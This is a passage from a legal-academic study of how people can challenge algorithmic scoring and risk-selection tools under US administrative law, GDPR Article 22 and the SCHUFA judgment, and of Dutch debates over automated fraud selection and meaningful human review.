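American law offers one way to bring that single case. An agency that wants to make a legislative rule, meaning one with binding force, must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them and explain the result, a process called notice and comment. Lindsay's *Timing Judicial Review of Agency Interpretations in Chevron's Shadow* explains that people can also challenge a legislative rule before the agency applies it to anyone. If a selection tool is a legislative rule, an agency that adopted it without notice and comment has probably acted unlawfully, and people can challenge the tool without waiting for a formal decision.

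In *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, Hylas (2017) points out that the tests for a legislative rule overlap with *Bennett*'s requirement of legal consequences. An agency that persuades a court that its tool is only guidance may therefore avoid early review as well as notice and comment.

Courts have not applied the label "legislative rule" consistently. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended a model for predicting levels of hazardous waste as only one of many tools that its officials used. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that officials kept some discretion but still held that the model was a legislative rule. In 2007 the same court refused the label to agreements in which the EPA promised not to take action against livestock operations while it developed a way to measure their emissions, even though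 those agreements left officials no discretion. Under the *McLouth* approach, a visa office could not defend System C simply by saying that officers may overrule the colour.

Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that software can bind officials by limiting what they can enter. Disability examiners for the Social Security Administration must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through a series of screens and generates the explanation that a court may later read. If the screens don't allow a lawful line of reasoning, the court sees a file without it and cannot tell that the software was the cause. In Talbert's clearer example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release as a possible recommendation in its risk assessment tool. One study estimated that this change cut releases by half.

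Talbert would apply the argument only where officials must use the software in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, the software restricts lawful reasoning across cases, and that restriction shapes the official record that courts review. These limits keep minor software changes out of rulemaking, but they would also exclude most upstream steps. A flag in System B does not restrict how an official reasons about a claim, and it may never appear in the record. Talbert's proposal is better suited to software that officials use to write decisions than to software that selects files.

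The APA exempts rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure, and an agency can argue that the order in which it opens files falls under that exemption. It can also argue that staff do not always follow the tool, which turns a legal question into a dispute about office practice. The Supreme Court has rejected broad challenges to how an agency runs a whole programme, as opposed to challenges to a particular action.

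Notice and comment can also be slow without being very informative. QDD did go through it, because the SSA had to amend its procedural rules. The SSA said in its notice that a model would score claims on factors such as medical history and treatment and pick those with a high probability of disability, but it gave no further detail. Engstrom and Ho oppose requiring the procedure for every algorithm, partly because it could discourage agencies from adopting useful ones.

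The study also considers whether an algorithm could weaken *Chaney*, which rested partly on the reasoning that an agency's refusal to act often gives a court nothing definite to examine. A model with a written objective might give the court something to examine. But courts could then review only the models they understood, which would give agencies a reason to prefer opaque ones. Interviews for the study confirmed that some officials had chosen where to pilot AI partly to avoid judicial scrutiny.

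Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for people to decide by hand, and compare the results with the tool's. A department running System A could do this by having recruiters read a random sample of all 1,000 applications without seeing the ranking. The comparison would show roughly how many suitable people the tool had ranked too low.

### The Dutch plan to amend the Awb

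The Netherlands has been considering whether to change its statute. In October 2024, a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Koekkoek c.s* (Koekkoek, 2024), noted that authorities had no explicit statutory duty to disclose and explain their use of algorithms in decisions. By then the government had asked the public for views on a discussion paper, *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*. The paper recognised that an algorithm's output may lead to a decision only after further work, or may never lead to one. One problem it listed was poor legal protection when officials use algorithms to supervise people or to make decisions.

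In July 2025 the interior ministry reported on the sixteen responses it had received (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). There was broad support for telling people more about the part an algorithm played in their case. A group of academics proposed extending the duty to give reasons in Article 3:46 of the Awb, so that an authority that used an algorithm to make a decision would have to explain in plain language which data and decision rules it used. Other respondents wanted public registers, so that journalists and interest groups could check whether a tool treats some group unreasonably badly. The association of municipalities asked for clear limits, so that authorities and courts would not have to work out what open-ended principles mean.

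The ministry agreed to study changes to the Awb. It thought the required explanation might depend on whether an algorithm made the whole decision or only a partial one, such as selecting someone for a check.

In its November 2025 letter, the ministry had already said that when risk selection leads to a check, and the check leads to a decision, this must be disclosed in the decision. Agencies replied that this would require extensive changes to their systems, which some might not manage. The ministry decided to start with selection aimed at fraud and other irregularities. By June 2026 some of the bodies in the risk selection study were working on such notices, and the ministry had promised to update parliament on the Awb research in October 2026.

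A separate bill to strengthen the Awb's safeguards also changes the duty to give reasons, but the ministry has kept the algorithm proposals out of it. Heerma (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, told parliament in June that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages, to take account of what agencies could carry out.

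The proposed addition to Article 3:46 would make it more realistic to raise a flaw later, because a person who receives a decision would know there was an algorithm to ask about. But the duty would apply only to a *besluit*. A claimant who dropped out during a check would receive no explanation, and Article 6:3 would still be an obstacle to challenging the selection separately.

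## When a score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR

Data protection law counts more things as decisions than administrative law does, and it binds private employers as well as public bodies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement. If a score or a place on a list can be such a decision, an applicant can invoke Article 22 without waiting for the formal decision.

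### The text of Article 22

Article 22(1) applies when there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their reliability, finances or performance at work. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble gives two examples of other significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention.

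An organisation may still take such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

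Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's data protection authorities treat it as a prohibition, which an organisation must obey even if nobody objects. This matters for the 950 applicants in System A, who do not know that they have anything to object to. The authorities also expect human involvement to be more than "a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if an official approves every score without thinking about it.

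The idea behind Article 22 goes back to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 turned it into a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The GDPR does not define "decision", and it is hard to say which step counts as the decision in a process with a score, a threshold, a check and an official at the end.

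### Five complications

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale identify five complications that arise when a process has several stages. Systems A, B and C illustrate most of them.

The level of human involvement in a process can vary between applicants. In System A, recruiters may read the top 50 applications carefully, but there is no meaningful human involvement for the other 950 applicants. An inspector who assesses the employer's process as a whole could still reasonably conclude that it includes meaningful human involvement. Article 22 helps those 950 people only if the inspector assesses human involvement separately for each applicant.

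It can also be unclear which step is the decision. In System B, a model calculates a score, a threshold chosen by a manager turns the score into a flag, one official checks the file and another decides the claim. If the decision is the flag, it was fully automated, but if it is the choice of threshold or the final award, a person made it.

It is also unclear whether a significant effect must actually occur or only be possible. Suppose System C rates some files red and officers refuse half of them, much as Croydon did in early 2017. If the effect must occur, the rating may be a decision only for the applicants who were refused, and the office cannot know whether Article 22 applies to an applicant when it assigns the rating. If a possible effect is enough, Article 22 also covers people whom the rating never harmed.

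Software can rule out an outcome before a person makes a real choice among those that remain. Hildebrandt's review for Jotwell mentions programs that infer how much someone is willing to pay, and people who use the result in decisions about insurance, housing, credit or recruitment. Suppose an insurer's program hides the two cheapest policies from its adviser whenever it predicts that a customer will pay more. The adviser can listen to the customer and sincerely recommend the best policy on the screen, but the customer has no chance of getting the two cheapest.

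Finally, focusing on the last step can lead people to overlook the earlier ones. A lawyer who asks whether software alone refused a visa in System C will find that an officer refused it, and may not go on to ask whether the colour was itself a decision under Article 22.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find interpretations of Article 22 that would be clear, fair and consistent in many realistic cases. Two years later, the EU's highest court had to attempt such an interpretation.

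### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It scores people to predict, for example, how likely they are to repay a loan. It assumes that someone will behave like other people with similar characteristics.

A lender turned down a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

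OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA, that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

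The Court read "decision" in Article 22(1) broadly, because the article covers acts with significant effects as well as legal ones, and because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The result of a calculation can therefore be a decision.

The Court spent only one paragraph on whether the decision was solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated. The Court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, so it did not matter here that a bank employee might handle the loan application later. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for people whom software sorts before an official sees them.

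The Court based its assessment of the score's effect on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A score with that much influence significantly affects the person, no matter who signs the refusal. The Court also described the score as playing a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

The judges then considered what would happen if scoring counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal were the only decision. SCHUFA would escape the limits in Article 22 even though its score had largely determined the refusal. OQ could not require SCHUFA to explain the logic behind her score, because SCHUFA would not have taken a decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court said this would leave a gap in legal protection and create a risk that companies would circumvent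 Article 22.

In *IBM*, the court that later decided *SCHUFA* made a company wait for the final act before bringing a challenge, partly because the company could then raise defects in the earlier steps. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* starts from a situation where the person would not get that opportunity by waiting.

Scoring that counts as a decision under Article 22 is unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies. Germany had a statute on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was enough to meet an exception, because it regulated how scores were used, not how they were calculated. The Court of Justice added that a national law authorising such decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination. The law must also let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the result.

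### In-house scores, partial reliance and rankings

After SCHUFA, an early step can be a decision even if another organisation acts later. The judgment also allows for two decisions in one process, since the Court accepted that the bank's refusal might fall under Article 22 too. The Court did not settle how to treat the many processes that are less like the one between a credit agency and a bank.

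In Systems A, B and C, the same organisation calculates and uses the score. These in-house scores should probably count as decisions too, although the Court's answer concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. Part of the Court's argument does not apply to them, because an office that runs its own model should be able to explain it. But the broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations take part, and it would be strange if a bank could avoid Article 22 by building its own copy of SCHUFA's model.

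The Court did not define strong reliance either. Croydon refused 51% of red visitor applications in early 2017, which is far from "almost all cases" but nearly thirteen times the 4% refusal rate for green ones. System C would fall outside Article 22 if strong reliance means that a bad rating practically guarantees refusal, but it would be much closer to being covered if a large change in the applicant's chances is enough.

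Refusal rates also cannot prove reliance. Suppose two banks each turn down 95 of 100 low-scoring applicants. Staff at one bank refuse them because of the score, while staff at the other assess income and debts without seeing the score and happen to reach the same results. To tell the banks apart, a court would need to see cases in which the score and the rest of the file disagreed, or find out what staff did when they had no score, and a refused applicant is unlikely to have either kind of evidence.

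Partial reliance on a score is awkward because the same formula can leave some people a real chance and others none. Suppose an employer averages an automated score and an interviewer's mark, each out of 100, and the pass mark is 60. An applicant with a score of 70 needs 50 from the interviewer. An applicant with a score of 20 needs 100, and anyone with a lower score fails whatever the interviewer's mark. The score alone therefore decides the outcome for the lowest scorers, even though the employer could truthfully say that it counts for only half.

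The Court treated the calculation of a score as itself the decision where the score plays a determining role, and this wording seems to cover people with good scores too. But OQ had failed to get a loan, so the Court also did not have to decide whether a potential effect is enough when the person has lost nothing.

System A looks like an easier case for Article 22 than System C, provided that a court examines each applicant's position and accepts that losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. The employer can argue that the ranking only provides an order and that a human recruiter chose where to stop. System A has no minimum score, and an applicant who comes 51st might have come 40th with the same score against weaker competition. But the recruiter knew only that the other 950 applicants were not in the top 50, so the employer relied completely on the ranking for those applicants,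 which is stronger reliance than in SCHUFA.

In System B, the official relies completely on the flag to choose which file to open, but may not rely on it at all to decide the claim. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends mainly on whether the check itself significantly affects the claimant.

### Two objections to the ruling

SCHUFA's argument that its clients make the decisions deserves more weight than its defeat in court suggests. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two lenders. One refuses everybody below a threshold, and the other treats the score as a minor factor. Article 22's prohibition then applies to the calculation for the first lender but not to the same calculation for the second, and SCHUFA may not know how each lender uses the score.

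The Court replied that the person needs an explanation that only the company that made the score can give. That company can also ask its clients how they use the scores and limit that use by contract. This is a good argument for requiring SCHUFA to explain its scores, but a weaker one for a prohibition that depends on how another company's staff behave. The safeguards are also a slightly awkward fit, because an employee at SCHUFA can correct a wrong entry but cannot grant the loan.

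The ruling may cover too much. Officials rely heavily on many automated results, including marks from computer-graded language tests and findings from programs that check documents for forgery. On the Court's reasoning, some of these results could also be decisions.

Article 22 still allows organisations to use the tools it covers if they fit within an exception and, usually, offer a human review. Recital 71 lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Human review is a reasonable requirement when a program has marked someone's genuine birth certificate as forged.

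A more practical problem is that an organisation can try to escape the rule by telling its staff to consider factors besides the score. Decisions may well improve if staff follow this instruction, but the organisation can show it to a regulator even if they don't, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they do.

### Applying the test to a public employment service

Suppose a public employment service uses software to predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work within a year, and sorts them into high, medium and low groups. The service offers most of its training places to the medium group, because it expects the high group to manage without training and the low group to benefit too little. An adviser meets every jobseeker and may move them to a different group.

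The grouping evaluates a person and has consequences, so it can be a decision in the broad sense used in SCHUFA. The software seems to play the determining role if advisers change the group for only three people in a hundred, but not if they change it for forty. A low figure could also mean that advisers consider each case and usually agree with the software. A court would want to know how long advisers have for each case, whether a change needs extra paperwork, and whether advisers learn things about people that the software does not take into account. It would also have to decide whether losing access to training is a significant effect, which seems likely for someone who has long been out of work.

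If Article 22 applies, the service needs an exception. A contract is an unlikely basis for a statutory service, and consent is doubtful when people depend on the office for their income. The remaining option is a law that authorises the profiling and contains the safeguards listed in SCHUFA. A statute that only tells the service to help people find work might not be enough.

### Rulings since 2023

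In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in another credit case, C-203/22, that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, an Austrian court followed this ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. This placed the duty to explain on the credit agency, as the Court of Justice had intended in SCHUFA.

The Dutch data protection authority has applied Article 22 to Uber, which both assessed its drivers and acted on the results. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825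 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation covered practices between 2018 and 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal.

The Uber case is of only limited help with in-house scores. The authority objected that no person had properly reviewed the deactivations. Article 22 is harder to apply when a person does review the case but gives the score a lot of weight.

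Since 5 February 2026, the UK's version of the GDPR has generally permitted significant automated decisions, including those about people applying for UK visas, subject to safeguards and unless they involve sensitive data. An EU visa office running System C would still have to consider the Article 22 prohibition and the SCHUFA judgment.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The EU may also change its own text. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, made the same objection and warned that automated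 decisions would become easier.

Member states' governments negotiate in the Council of the EU, and their first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. EDRi welcomed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the Commission's change to the structure of Article 22.

A narrower amendment came back in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note by the presidency, describes a text that keeps the prohibition and clarifies the exception for contracts. Under this text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Recital 38 of the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains the same clarification and adds that an organisation with several equally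 effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

Some businesses wanted the article changed much more. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a lobbying letter in the German parliament's register, complained that the Council's April text was practically the same as the current article.

The clarification could still matter for System A. An employer that could pay recruiters to read all 1,000 applications may find it hard to argue today that automated rejection is necessary for an employment contract. Under the Council's wording, the fact that people could read the applications would no longer defeat that argument. The employer would presumably still need some reason for automating, and it would have to offer applicants human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Benefits and visa offices would gain little, because they do not normally make contracts with applicants.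 Since the April and June drafts keep the basic prohibition, the broad reading of "decision" in SCHUFA would probably still apply under them.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* focuses on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and does not mention Article 22. The European Parliament should adopt its position in February 2027. The two institutions can begin negotiating the final text with the Commission only after that.

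## When being selected for checks is a significant effect

System B's flag on a benefit claim can fall under Article 22 only if being checked affects the claimant about as seriously as a change in their legal position would. Dutch lawyers and officials have argued about whether it does since the SCHUFA judgment, because much of their government's work depends on the answer. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets public bodies automate decisions unless they are based on profiling, which risk selection usually involves. If selection by computer alone has a significant effect, an office therefore needs a specific statute allowing it. Çapkurt's *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025) reports that no Dutch sector had one.

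### The childcare benefits model and SyRI

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often wrongly, and demanded large sums back. Until 2020 its benefits office used a self-learning risk model, built by Deloitte, to select claims for investigation. Çapkurt describes what happened to the model's scores, drawing largely on a 2023 investigation by the accountancy firm PwC.

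A high score sent a claim to a special team, whose staff knew that the claim was high-risk but not why. They told PwC that they asked for evidence, as instructed, and may have searched it especially carefully for something that would confirm the score. Parents had to produce annual statements, records of childcare hours and proof of payment, sometimes for several years. The model selected a disproportionate number of people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000.

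A high score could also bring in the fraud team, which could put the person on a fraud register. Half the people on that register were also on a watch list, so for a long time officials examined every new claim or change they made. PwC could not establish how often the score led to registration, because other signals could also lead to it. But the office also put forward 561 suspicious addresses for joint investigations with other agencies, and for 56 of them the score was the only reason. The scores had these effects even though, as a finance minister told parliament, an employee always decided the claim itself.

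In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a system that the social affairs ministry used to search for possible fraud. SyRI produced risk reports on individuals. A report could stay on file for two years, the agencies in a project could use it for up to 20 months, and police and prosecutors could ask about it. The court held that a report had no legal effect but did have a significant effect on the person's private life, even if no investigation followed.

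Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024) notes that the wording does not make clear whether the court was applying Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court left open whether SyRI breached Article 22, and struck down the SyRI legislation under Article 8. The legislation did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher fraud risk, and gave no information about how the model worked. No one told people that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not defend themselves.

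### The state lawyer's opinion

In March 2024 Pels Rijcken, the law firm that acts for the Dutch state, advised the finance ministry on software that sorts tax returns and benefit claims into those a computer can settle and those an official should check. The ministry supplied ten sample rules, and the firm thought eight involved profiling. One of the eight picked out people deducting mortgage interest for the first time, because they often make mistakes. The other two rules only verified facts, for instance by comparing a claimed disability credit with another agency's records.

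The firm thought that selecting someone for a check very probably had a significant effect, although it accepted that selection does not in itself change the person's legal position. It reasoned that a court would look at everything the selection could lead to. The person may spend more time on the claim, wait longer for the result and be legally required to supply information. Officials are more likely to find irregularities, which can cost the person money, and they may check the same person again in later years.

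The opinion relied partly on two April 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about taxi platforms. One concerned Ola, which gave its drivers a fraud probability score and classed them as suspicious or not suspicious. Ola argued that the score was only for internal use. The court held that it significantly affected drivers because it determined whether Ola took further measures against them. A bad score also implied a serious accusation, which could lead to a report to the regulator and the loss of a taxi licence. Ola had eventually classed the drivers in the case as not suspicious, but the court thought this did not make the score less important.

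Pels Rijcken also considered two arguments that selection does not have a significant effect. The first was that selection does not change the rules officials apply to the claim, so it could count as a minor preparatory step. The firm thought this technically sound, but replied that a manual check is more likely to uncover problems and so can change the result in practice. The second was that officials may check anyone, so nobody can complain of being chosen. The firm replied that using a legal power selectively can itself have a significant effect on the people selected. It warned that no court had yet ruled on a case like this.

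### The data protection authority's five conditions

In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave the finance ministry a more reassuring answer in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The advice still defines "decision" very broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. Sending a tax return to an official and letting it through are both decisions in this sense. The authority also thought that a potential effect is enough, so the test is whether this kind of decision can significantly affect people, whatever happened to the person complaining.

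It concluded that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific statute on five conditions:

1. The body has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
2. The body checks periodically whether discrimination is occurring all the same.
3. Selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
4. Selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
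5. The person can learn about the selection, at the latest when the body announces its formal decision.

The authority's third condition is that a human must come between the automated decision and its consequences. If the consequence is a fine, an official who examines the file before imposing it meets this condition. But if the check itself is the consequence, the official who carries it out comes too late, because the computer has already selected the person to be checked. The authority's position therefore works only if most checks are not significant effects.

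Its argument for this has three premises:

- The extra time and effort of an ordinary, foreseeable check is not a significant effect.
- A greater chance that officials will find real errors is not a significant effect either.
- Repeated selection, sharing the flag with others, or a greater chance of serious harm can be a significant effect.

### A request for papers

The first premise is sensible for a letter asking a claimant to send in a payslip, because if such a letter counted as a significant effect, an office could automate hardly any of its letters.

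But the authority applied the premise much more widely. In the tax case, it covered a late assessment, a review of the whole return and even a full audit of a self-employed person's books, which can take days. EU guidelines on Article 22 warn that something with little effect on most people may significantly affect vulnerable people, such as those in financial difficulty. Many benefit claimants are in financial difficulty, so a delay that only annoys a taxpayer expecting a refund could leave a claimant unable to pay the rent.

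The premise also covers only the effort of answering, and some people do not manage to answer. Suppose System B flags 1,000 claims in a month, and 40 people who were entitled to the benefit give up because they cannot find the papers. For them, the request had the same result as a refusal. The authority accepts that potential effects count, so before an office calls the request insignificant, it should find out how many flagged claimants drop out. It would have to compare their dropout rate with that of similar claimants it did not flag, because some of those claimants also give up.

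The authority limited the premise to normal cases and to checks that do not automatically bring drastic consequences. An office that automatically stopped payments until the documents arrived probably could not rely on it.

### An unannounced home visit

The authority's example of a drastic consequence is an unannounced home visit. The office needs a specific statute if the computer in effect decides who gets a visit, but not if an official assesses the case first and could decide against one.

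The authority added that this official must know how the selection rule works. Çapkurt objects that Article 22 does not mention what officials know, and is meant to prevent a visit that rests on the score alone. On Çapkurt's view, the problem would be an official who understands the model perfectly but visits everyone it flags. The authority would also worry about an official who reads each file and visits only when something in it looks wrong, but who knows nothing about the model and so cannot tell whether the flag was justified. Çapkurt's reading is closer to SCHUFA, where the Court of Justice asked how strongly the score influenced the bank, although knowing how the model works still helps an official disagree with it.

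### Selection every year

The authority thought that one full review of a tax return was not significant, but that reviews could become significant if the same person faced one every year. An office that picks a new 5% of claimants at random each year will check each claimant once in twenty years on average. If being picked once leads to selection in every later year, someone picked in the first year will be checked twenty times over the same period.

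The Amsterdam court's Uber ruling supports adding effects up in this way. Uber averaged passengers' ratings of each driver and could deactivate drivers with low averages. A single rating does little, but the court held that calculating the average significantly affected drivers, even if only indirectly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also concluded from the two rulings that a series of decisions matters more when each one affects a driver's income. If a platform's allocation of rides costs a driver one €12 fare a day, the driver loses €3,000 over 250 working days.

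A benefits check does not normally cost the claimant income each time, so the comparison is imperfect. Repeated checks can also be reasonable, for example when someone's return has been wrong three years running, and one of the finance ministry's ten sample rules used corrections from earlier years. But such a rule can reinforce itself. Suppose two taxpayers make the same mistake and the office checks only one of them. The following year, only that taxpayer has a correction on file, so the rule is more likely to select them again.

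The authority did not say how many checks are too many. It told the ministry to map such effects, especially those that might recur, and to change or drop the rules that cause them. New legislation would be appropriate only if the effect was necessary, which might be the case for sharing profiles to combat fraud.

### A correct sanction after unequal selection

The second premise is that people cannot complain about a greater chance of being caught in a real error. The authority argued that everyone who claims money from the state can expect some checking. It also argued that a correct result, which the law intends for anyone in the same position, does not significantly affect a person in the relevant sense.

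Çapkurt replies that whether officials investigate should not depend on an algorithm alone. This does not fully answer the argument, because it concerns only the automation, not how much selection affects people. Pels Rijcken's point about selective use of a power is a better answer because it concerns an effect on the person. Two people may have made the same error, but only the one selected has to pay.

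In the earlier example, two groups of benefit claimants had equal error rates, but uneven flagging led the office to correct one group four times as often. On the second premise alone, nobody was significantly affected, because each correction was right. The authority avoided this result by adding that if selection rules give certain groups or individuals a structurally and substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations, this can become a significant effect once it is serious enough. It gave no figure, so it is unclear whether four times as often would be enough.

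The first two conditions offer these claimants a more direct route. An office discriminates if it treats groups differently without an objective justification, whether or not Article 22 applies. If the groups' error rates were equal, the office would struggle to justify flagging 20% of one group and 5% of the other.

A US court would probably treat the improper selection as harmless error and uphold the sanction. Dutch courts may exclude evidence that an office obtained unlawfully, and according to Çapkurt they usually do so if the office breached a fundamental right. A breach of the GDPR alone does not have the same result. A claimant who made a real error therefore has a reason to argue that the profiling violated Article 8, because the sanction may not stand without the evidence.

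### Çapkurt's wider critique

Çapkurt also argues that three of the five conditions do not affect whether Article 22 applies. Testing for discrimination beforehand, testing again later and telling people about the selection are all important duties under the GDPR. But a bank that tested its model thoroughly and told every customer about it would still be making automated decisions if the model alone refused loans. If an official made the decisions, an office that skipped the tests would break other rules, but the decisions would not become automated.

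The other objection is that the authority overlooked the right to private life under Article 8. Any interference with that right needs a basis in law, and the more serious the interference, the more precise the law must be. In 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court held that tax inspectors had no sufficiently precise legal basis for using a year of number-plate photographs to select drivers for investigation. But the highest Dutch social security court has accepted a general power to investigate welfare claims as a basis for risk profiling. Article 8 therefore does not require a dedicated statute for every tool, but telling agencies that they need none is risky.

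The authority replied publicly that it had never meant to analyse Article 22 alone, and that conditions going beyond the article showed that it had taken fundamental rights into account (summarised in Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*). This is a fair defence of the conditions as advice on good practice, but it also means that meeting all five does not prove that a tool is outside Article 22.

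Zwenne, van der Voorn and Zamani, whose article the same study discusses, thought the authority had taken two inconsistent approaches. It accepted that selection could itself be an Article 22 decision, but cleared the tax system because an official handled the selected returns. They saw merit in both approaches, but found more support in the case law for treating selection as an automated decision in its own right whenever it significantly affects someone.

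The government accepted the authority's advice in December 2024 but said each process needed its own assessment. It concluded that agencies already met the conditions to varying degrees and had to improve. According to Çapkurt, it also used the advice to set aside a request from parliament to publish all the government's profiling algorithms, on the grounds that Article 22 did not cover the tools. That reasoning is circular, because finding out whether officials merely follow a tool's scores requires first examining how they use it.

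### What Dutch agencies say they do

Drouen and colleagues studied how government agencies worked in practice. A network of public service bodies commissioned the study, and the interior ministry paid for it. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 86 bodies and received 36 complete responses. After a follow-up, 50 bodies had answered the question of whether they used automated risk selection. Of these, 22% said they did, 68% said they did not, and 10% did not know. The researchers also held group interviews with 11 bodies, some of which were still drawing up lists of their own tools, but did not examine any tool in use.

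In June 2026 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, the interior ministry, told parliament that in the practice studied an official always handles the file between the risk selection and any formal decision. The researchers reported only that nearly all the bodies interviewed said this. The bodies were confident that selection had no influence on the outcome, but offered no evidence for it. An official who knows that a computer picked the file may well examine it more strictly.

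Even if the ministry is right, the finding concerns the wrong stage of the process for anyone who thinks the check itself is the significant effect. Drouen and colleagues describe an inspector who receives a case from the system, reads the records, visits the person's home and then imposes a fine if there has been a violation. A human clearly decides on the fine, but a human decides on the visit only if the inspector can choose not to make it after reading the records.

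Agencies also differ in what they tell the official. Some withhold the reasons for selection so that staff will judge the file without prejudice, which conflicts with the authority's view that staff must know how the rule works. In the childcare benefits team, staff knew that a claim was high-risk but not why, so they had reason to be suspicious but no way to test the suspicion. One agency in the study hides the score and adds randomly chosen people to the list, so its advisers cannot tell why anyone is on it. This protects people from suspicion better than telling staff only that someone is high-risk, but it does not meet the authority's requirement that staff know how the rule works. The ministry supports more research into how selection influences staff. The Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to the June letter,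 records that the government's guidance on algorithms now recommends such research.

The agencies were weaker on the first two conditions. All 11 reviewed their tools periodically in some way, but most had no fixed procedure for checking whether the results were discriminatory. Some pointed out that data protection law makes it hard to use the sensitive data such a test requires. The annex describes how the Dutch employee insurance agency got around this when testing one tool. It linked its records to data on sex and migration background held by the national statistics office, without seeing the sensitive data itself.

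On the fourth condition, interviewees said their agencies did not keep or share the results of risk selection. If so, most of the harm that SyRI and the benefits model caused by circulating scores should not recur. The researchers could not rule out that some older tools select the same people more often. The ministry acknowledged that agencies remain unsure what other significant effects selection might have, and promised research into when a specific statute would protect people better.

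These agencies' decisions do not mention risk selection, perhaps partly because many agencies believe it makes no difference to the result. This omission makes it much harder for a claimant whom an office has checked three years in a row to argue that selection is a significant effect. Repetition is one of the best grounds for that argument, but the claimant cannot tell whether the same rule picked them each time or they were unlucky.

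## When a human reviewer makes a real difference

An official who handles a file between a flag and a formal decision, as the Dutch interior ministry says one always does, protects the claimant only if that official can come to a different conclusion from the tool. Meaningful human involvement is review by a person who is in a position to do this. It has five parts:

- The reviewer knows what the tool predicts, roughly how, and where it tends to go wrong.
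- The reviewer has information about the case beyond the tool's output.
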